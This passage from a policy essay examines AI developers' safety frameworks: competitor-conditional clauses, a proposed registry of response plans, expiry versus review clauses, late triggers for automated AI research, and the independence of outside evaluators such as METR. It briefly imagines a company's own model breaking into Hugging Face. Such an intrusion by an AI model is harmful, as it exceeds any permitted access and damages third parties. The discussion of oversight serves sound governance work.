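Some frameworks also specify when a company may lower its standards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In early 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework it had published might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures.

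In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now promises only what it expects to achieve alone, and says it can't commit to following its recommendations for the industry if other companies don't.

The argument for such clauses is that a pause by one developer could move risk elsewhere. Anthropic says that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. A promise that a company will break under pressure may also be worse than no promise, because other people rely on it. For this reason, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

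But a safeguard can be worth keeping even when most of the harm it blocks moves elsewhere. Suppose a developer receives 30% of all dangerous requests and its filter stops 90% of them, which blocks 27 of every 100 units of harm. If 80% of the refused users get equally harmful help from a competitor with no filter, the filter still prevents 5.4 units. The sacrifice is pointless only if dk is close to 1 or the filter's drawbacks outweigh the remaining benefit.

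Safeguards inside a company's research systems should depend much less on what competitors do than safeguards that refuse users' requests. Users can take a refused request to a competitor, but a competitor's carelessness doesn't make it less harmful for OpenAI's own model to break into Hugging Face. Safeguards on research systems may still slow the company down, though.

The main objection is that these clauses let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Suppose three developers' filters stop 90%, 80% and 50% of dangerous requests. If the first two need only stay ahead of the third, both can drop to 51%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make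 a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Conditional clauses can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can show it has contained catastrophic risk. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for the model's safety. However, it admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether these conditions apply. A competitor's release without safeguards, which would let OpenAI relax its own standards, is much easier to observe. If companies want such clauses to raise standards as well as lower them, they need to reveal more to each other.

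### A registry of planned responses

Mengesha's proposed registry, in which companies and government agencies file their plans for a shared list of scenarios, could supply some of this information. A company that intended to relax its safeguards after a competitor's release would have to file that plan in advance. A reviewer might then notice that three companies each planned to relax their safeguards in response to the others.

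Mengesha wants each plan to state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Drills and real incidents would show which scenarios to revise. The public might see the scenarios but not the plans, which could reveal weaknesses to an attacker.

To discourage empty promises, an organisation could post a bond that it loses if it fails to act when a trigger is reached. The bond would have to be large. If a company saved $100 million by ignoring a trigger, and the authority had a 50% chance of proving that it had done so, the company would still gain on average from breaking its promise if the bond was less than $200 million. The registry could also reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, but reviewers would need to make sure they were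 not rewarding plans just for being well written.

Mengesha argues that starting an imperfect registry now is better than waiting for a perfect one, and that it could begin with a few willing organisations, a list of scenarios, a reviewer and regular exercises. This is plausible because a small trial would cost little. The main danger is that organisations could treat filing a plan as sufficient preparation and become falsely confident.

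### Expiry and review clauses

A review clause requires officials to re-examine a rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. An expiry clause ends the rule unless the legislature renews it. Legislatures often do nothing, so the choice of clause can determine whether the rule stays in force.

As the two-year example showed, a government needs stronger evidence to adopt a safeguard that it can't repeal. An expiry clause makes a safeguard easier to end, so it can justify acting on weaker evidence. But the clause doesn't help companies recover what they have already spent on compliance, and it may encourage them to spend as little as possible and wait for the rule to lapse.

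A safeguard can also expire before there is enough evidence to judge it. In 1994, the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years, but exempted those that people already owned. In 2004, the criminologist Christopher Koper reported to the Justice Department that it was still too early to assess the ban's effect on gun crime, largely because so many exempt magazines remained in circulation. Congress let the ban expire that September.

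Whether a rule expires or continues by default should depend on which mistake is harder to undo. A rule that burdens many harmless users could expire after three years unless an evaluation supports it. A rule against an irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model, should continue unless an evaluation gives a reason to remove it. In both cases, reporting duties should last longer than the restrictions, or the government will stop receiving evidence just when it has to decide whether to bring the rule back.

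### Late triggers, captured reviews and constant change

Even a well-designed trigger may come too late. Anthropic, for example, considers its threshold for automated research met if AI seems to be helping the company make as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and the trend is likely to accelerate further. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

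*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's unpublished figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It had also acknowledged that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only afterwards.

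Acting on a forecast can give a developer time to fix a safeguard before the risk becomes unacceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that keeps testing its safeguards after release and estimates the risk one month ahead, because it needs up to a month to fix a problem. It acts if the forecast approaches the risk limit, even when the current risk is acceptable. The month is only an illustration, and a developer that underestimates how long repairs take will still be late. Forecasts also cause more false alarms than measurements and are harder for outsiders to check.

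Reviews can also fail because the reviewer depends on the company under review. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. But Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published review, and METR could disclose only that information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. This is much better than no outside review, but the public still can't check the most important figures.

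A law could stop companies withdrawing access from evaluators whose results they dislike. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation on audits and on evaluators who work inside AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, which such a law would regulate, so legislators should also consult people it would not regulate when drafting it. Independent reviewers also need to do more than read documents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that staff can use AI to write a coherent safety document that nobody properly understands. It recommends testing whether the decision-maker can explain the document's argument and predict what would undermine it.

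Finally, every correction has a drawback. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and two of them changed how it defines the threshold for automated research. Some of these changes fixed real problems, but it is difficult to hold anyone to a threshold that keeps changing. Checking too often can also make the checks worse. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

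A government can avoid needless changes by using separate triggers for switching to a rule and switching back. Suppose each switch between the strict and weaker rules costs 4 units. On the same assumptions as before, the government should replace the strict rule only if its dk would be above about 0.38, and return to it only if its dk would be below about 0.21. Between those values, switching in either direction would gain too little to justify the cost.
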